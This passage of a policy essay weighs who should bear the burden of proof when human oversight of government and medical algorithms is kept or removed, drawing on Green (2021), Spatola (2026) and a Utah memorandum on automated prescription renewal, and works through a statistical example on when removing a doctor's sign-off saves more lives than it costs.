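### Who should have to prove what?

Much of the disagreement about human checks is over who bears the burden of proof. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) would place it on those who want to rely on a human check. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement then does harm, because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for it.

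Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional review in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. Until it produced that evidence, regulators would presume that the oversight was ineffective. In the second stage, the public could examine the agency's justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

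Experiments on automation bias support Green's presumption, but policymakers have not adopted it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI. Testing oversight is expensive, however, and results from one office may not apply to another. A small town that can't afford the study might give up a useful system, leaving its residents with slower and perhaps less accurate decisions by officials, who are also untested. Regulators could reduce this cost by paying for shared tests of common systems.

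Supporters of a precautionary approach would place the burden of proof on those who want to remove a check. Their case is strongest when errors are irreversible or could affect many people before anyone notices, because a clean record does little to rule out a fault that has not happened yet. An organisation can also dismiss its reviewers in a week but may need years to train new ones. This argument assumes that the check works. If reviewers catch almost none of the errors planted to test them, precaution is no reason to keep them, and the money would be better spent on audits or backups.

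Delay in loosening a human check can also harm patients. In its memorandum on Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while software can renew a prescription in minutes. It cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed leads to $100 billion to $300 billion a year in avoidable US health spending. These delays and costs are reasons to loosen the check sooner, but they do not show that the system is safe.

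The amount of evidence required before removing a sign-off should depend on how much harm is done by waiting for it. Suppose a service renews prescriptions for 30,000 patients a year, one renewal each, and one patient in 3,000, or ten a year, dies because of the wait for a doctor's approval. If careful reviewers find no potentially fatal mistake in the first 3,000 renewals, the rate of such mistakes could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 30 deaths a year without the doctor. After 9,000 renewals without one, the upper limit falls to one in 3,000, and removing the approval is unlikely to cause more deaths than it prevents. Requiring 30,000 would take another eight months or so, during which about seven patients would die because of the wait.
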